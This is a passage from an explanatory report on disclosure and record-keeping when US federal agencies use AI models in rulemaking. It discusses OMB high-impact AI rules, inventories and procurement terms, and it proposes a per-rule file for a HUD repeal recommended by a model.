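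The recommendation does not cover the harder task of choosing which rules to eliminate to reduce burdens, which is much closer to what DOGE wanted from SweetREX. But when a tool's analysis influences a new rulemaking, the Conference urges the agency to disclose the tool and explain how it contributed. The tenants want to know almost exactly that, but agencies may ignore the Conference's advice.

The Administrative Conference of the United States is studying how agencies process public comments, including how they buy and use AI to do it. The Conference began looking for consultants in April 2026, and they will take part in a plenary session in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). The Conference is accepting public comments on the project until December 28, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky*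 (2026). A recommendation adopted in June 2028 would come almost two and a half years after DOGE's original deadline for repealing half of all rules.

### What binds agencies now

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the main rules for federal use of AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing, or health and safety. The memorandum's list of 15 kinds of use presumed to be high-impact includes medical diagnosis and screening job applicants, but not rulemaking.

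OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so it may not be enough for HUD to argue that SweetREX was not high-impact because staff made every decision. The classification depends partly on how far the decision rests on the output, and a reviewer who enters AGREE and leaves the explanation blank has recorded no other basis for the decision. For SweetREX to count as high-impact, HUD would also have to concede that repealing the rule significantly affects housing or safety.

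For high-impact AI, an agency must test the tool before using it, write an impact assessment, and have someone outside the development team review that assessment. A named official must then sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were doing this. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so the tenants could not sue to enforce the assessment requirement, but they could cite a missing assessment as a sign of carelessness.

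A 2022 statute also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets them report common uses collectively, including "generating first drafts of documents" and summarizing long reports. An agency that drafted 50 preambles with a model could therefore report them all in one line. For uses that need their own entry, the form covers the vendor, the purpose and the outputs, but has no field for the prompt or the rules that the tool affected.

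HUD's inventory omits SweetREX, although agencies must list tools that are in development or being piloted as well as finished ones. The guidance allows agencies to withhold an entry under a FOIA exemption, but not to prevent embarrassment. HUD might have invoked an exemption, treated the tool as a drafting aid, or simply failed to list it. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

The closest thing to a general duty of disclosure is an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020. Jones and Ünel note that it directs agencies to disclose "relevant information regarding their use of AI" to the public. The order is still in force, and OMB cites it as one of the authorities for the inventories. It does not require disclosure for each rule and, like most executive orders, gives outsiders no right to sue.

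Congress has not filled the gap. The Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act, H.R. 67, would build AI into agencies' reviews of existing rules and add it as a tool for assessing mass comments, according to Skerry, whose organization opposes the bill. Skerry describes no provision requiring agencies to disclose a model's role in a particular rule. The bill was still pending in May 2026 and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

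### What an agency can learn from its vendor

An agency cannot disclose information about a model that its vendor has not shared. The government buys most AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the part of its purchasing rules that treats it much like any other commercial customer. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem explain in *FAR from the APA* (Notice & Comment) that under these terms a vendor need not give an agency more rights than other buyers get. Agencies therefore have little power to demand training data, model weights (the numbers inside the model) or audit logs.

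Goodwin and Salem conclude that an agency using AI in rulemaking generally cannot buy the underlying model this way and still comply with the APA. They recommend that agencies use Part 15 instead, which takes longer but allows them to negotiate special terms. OMB memoranda cannot solve the problem alone because they bind agencies directly but vendors only through contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause that would bind its contractors directly on issues such as data control. Technology companies objected that it threatened their intellectual property.

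That conclusion goes too far for most repeals. HUD can justify ending the record-keeping rule with inspection figures and a reading of the statute, and neither depends on Gemini's training data. The model's weights would not help a judge much either, since nobody can find the reason for one recommendation by reading billions of numbers. OMB already tells agencies without access to a high-impact model to test it in other ways, such as querying it and observing the answers.

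A rulemaking agency would benefit more from contract terms that guarantee a fixed version of the model, warning before the vendor changes or withdraws it, a copy of the logs, and permission to publish prompts and outputs. Many vendors already let business customers choose a dated version, so an agency could ask for one even in a commercial purchase. Asking a vendor to keep an old version available until a lawsuit ends, possibly years later, would be more unusual.

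OMB has pushed for special terms in agencies' contracts for language models. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies so that those contracts require compliance with the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles". The memorandum lapses two years after its issue unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

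Purchasing policy as a whole, however, is moving toward fewer requirements. The FAR Council, which writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), wants to drop requirements from commercial purchases unless there is a specific reason to keep them. In June 2026, it issued the first four of 12 planned proposals to rewrite the regulation, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

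### A file for one rule

The legal group Governing for Impact, which Skerry quotes, says an agency should be ready to explain how developers designed and adjusted the tool, how the agency prompted it, and how staff checked its answers. Jones and Ünel propose that agencies name the model and its vendor, disclose the stages at which they used it and the inputs they gave it, and invite comment on those choices.

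Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking but, as a fallback, wants a clear label on every document that AI helped produce. Word processors now include AI, so nearly every preamble could carry the label, and a label alone would soon mean little. The tenants would learn more from a sentence stating that a model had compared the rule with the statute and estimated the savings.

The table combines these proposals with the court decisions on agencies' reasons. It shows what HUD's file on the record-keeping rule might contain if a model had recommended the repeal.

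| Item | Possible entry | Doctrine it mainly serves | Does the law require it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, version, settings and date of each run | *State Farm*, if HUD cites the output as evidence | No |
| Prompt | The full instructions, including any standing criteria | *Department of Commerce*, as evidence that the reason was not contrived | No, though *Portland Cement* may require HUD to disclose a prompt behind a published estimate |
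| Source texts | The statute, the rule, its original preamble and the inspection figures | *State Farm*'s duty to consider the important aspects of a problem | Yes, in the administrative record, if decision-makers considered them |
| Repeated runs | Five runs, four for "delete" and one for "keep" | *State Farm*'s demand for consistent treatment | No |
| Reviewer's own analysis | What the records are for and whether one year would be enough, written before the reviewer sees the model's rationale | Section 553's duty of consideration, and *Chenery* if the official adopts the analysis | HUD must consider the matter and publish reasons, but need not keep a separate analysis |
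| Disagreements | An inspector's objection and HUD's answer | *State Farm*'s duty to deal with contrary evidence | Only for significant public comments, not for staff objections |
| Date of decision | When the authorized official signed, and what that official had read | *Chenery* | Yes for the signed rule, no for the list of what the official read |

National Archives guidance treats AI material that an agency relies on in a decision as a record, so federal records law would protect part of this file once it existed. The law would not require HUD to run the prompt five times or write down an inspector's doubts.

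HUD could publish the model version, the prompt and the source texts with its proposal and keep the reviewer's notes private. The tenants could then point out that nobody had given the model the original rule's preamble, and HUD could fix the omission before deciding.

Nobody seems to have measured how long such a file takes to prepare, but a rough guess is two and a half hours. This assumes that the software saves the versions, prompts and runs automatically, and that a reviewer spends ten minutes checking them. Reading the rule, the statute and the old preamble might take 90 minutes, writing the analysis 40, and recording disagreements and the decision another ten. Record-keeping would therefore add only about 20 minutes to the reading and analysis that somebody should do before repealing a rule anyway.

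Adding the file would raise DOGE's figure from 2.4 hours per rule to 4.9, still 86 percent less than the 36 hours it assumed without the tool. But files for all 1,083 HUD sections would take about 2,700 hours. To finish them in two weeks, HUD would need about 34 people working on them full time.

Skerry thinks the checking could cancel out the savings, because verifying a record that a model assembled, and finding what it left out, would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves. Skerry offers no measurements. The claim is plausible for a rule that rests on hundreds of scientific studies, but much less so for one that requires keeping records for three years.

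Such a file could also help an agency's opponents in court, which is a less respectable reason not to keep one. If an inspector wrote that tenants need the repair records, the tenants could quote that note in their brief against HUD. But if HUD kept no file and the tenants persuaded a judge to look beyond the preamble, HUD would have no evidence from the time of the decision that anyone had thought about the repeal.
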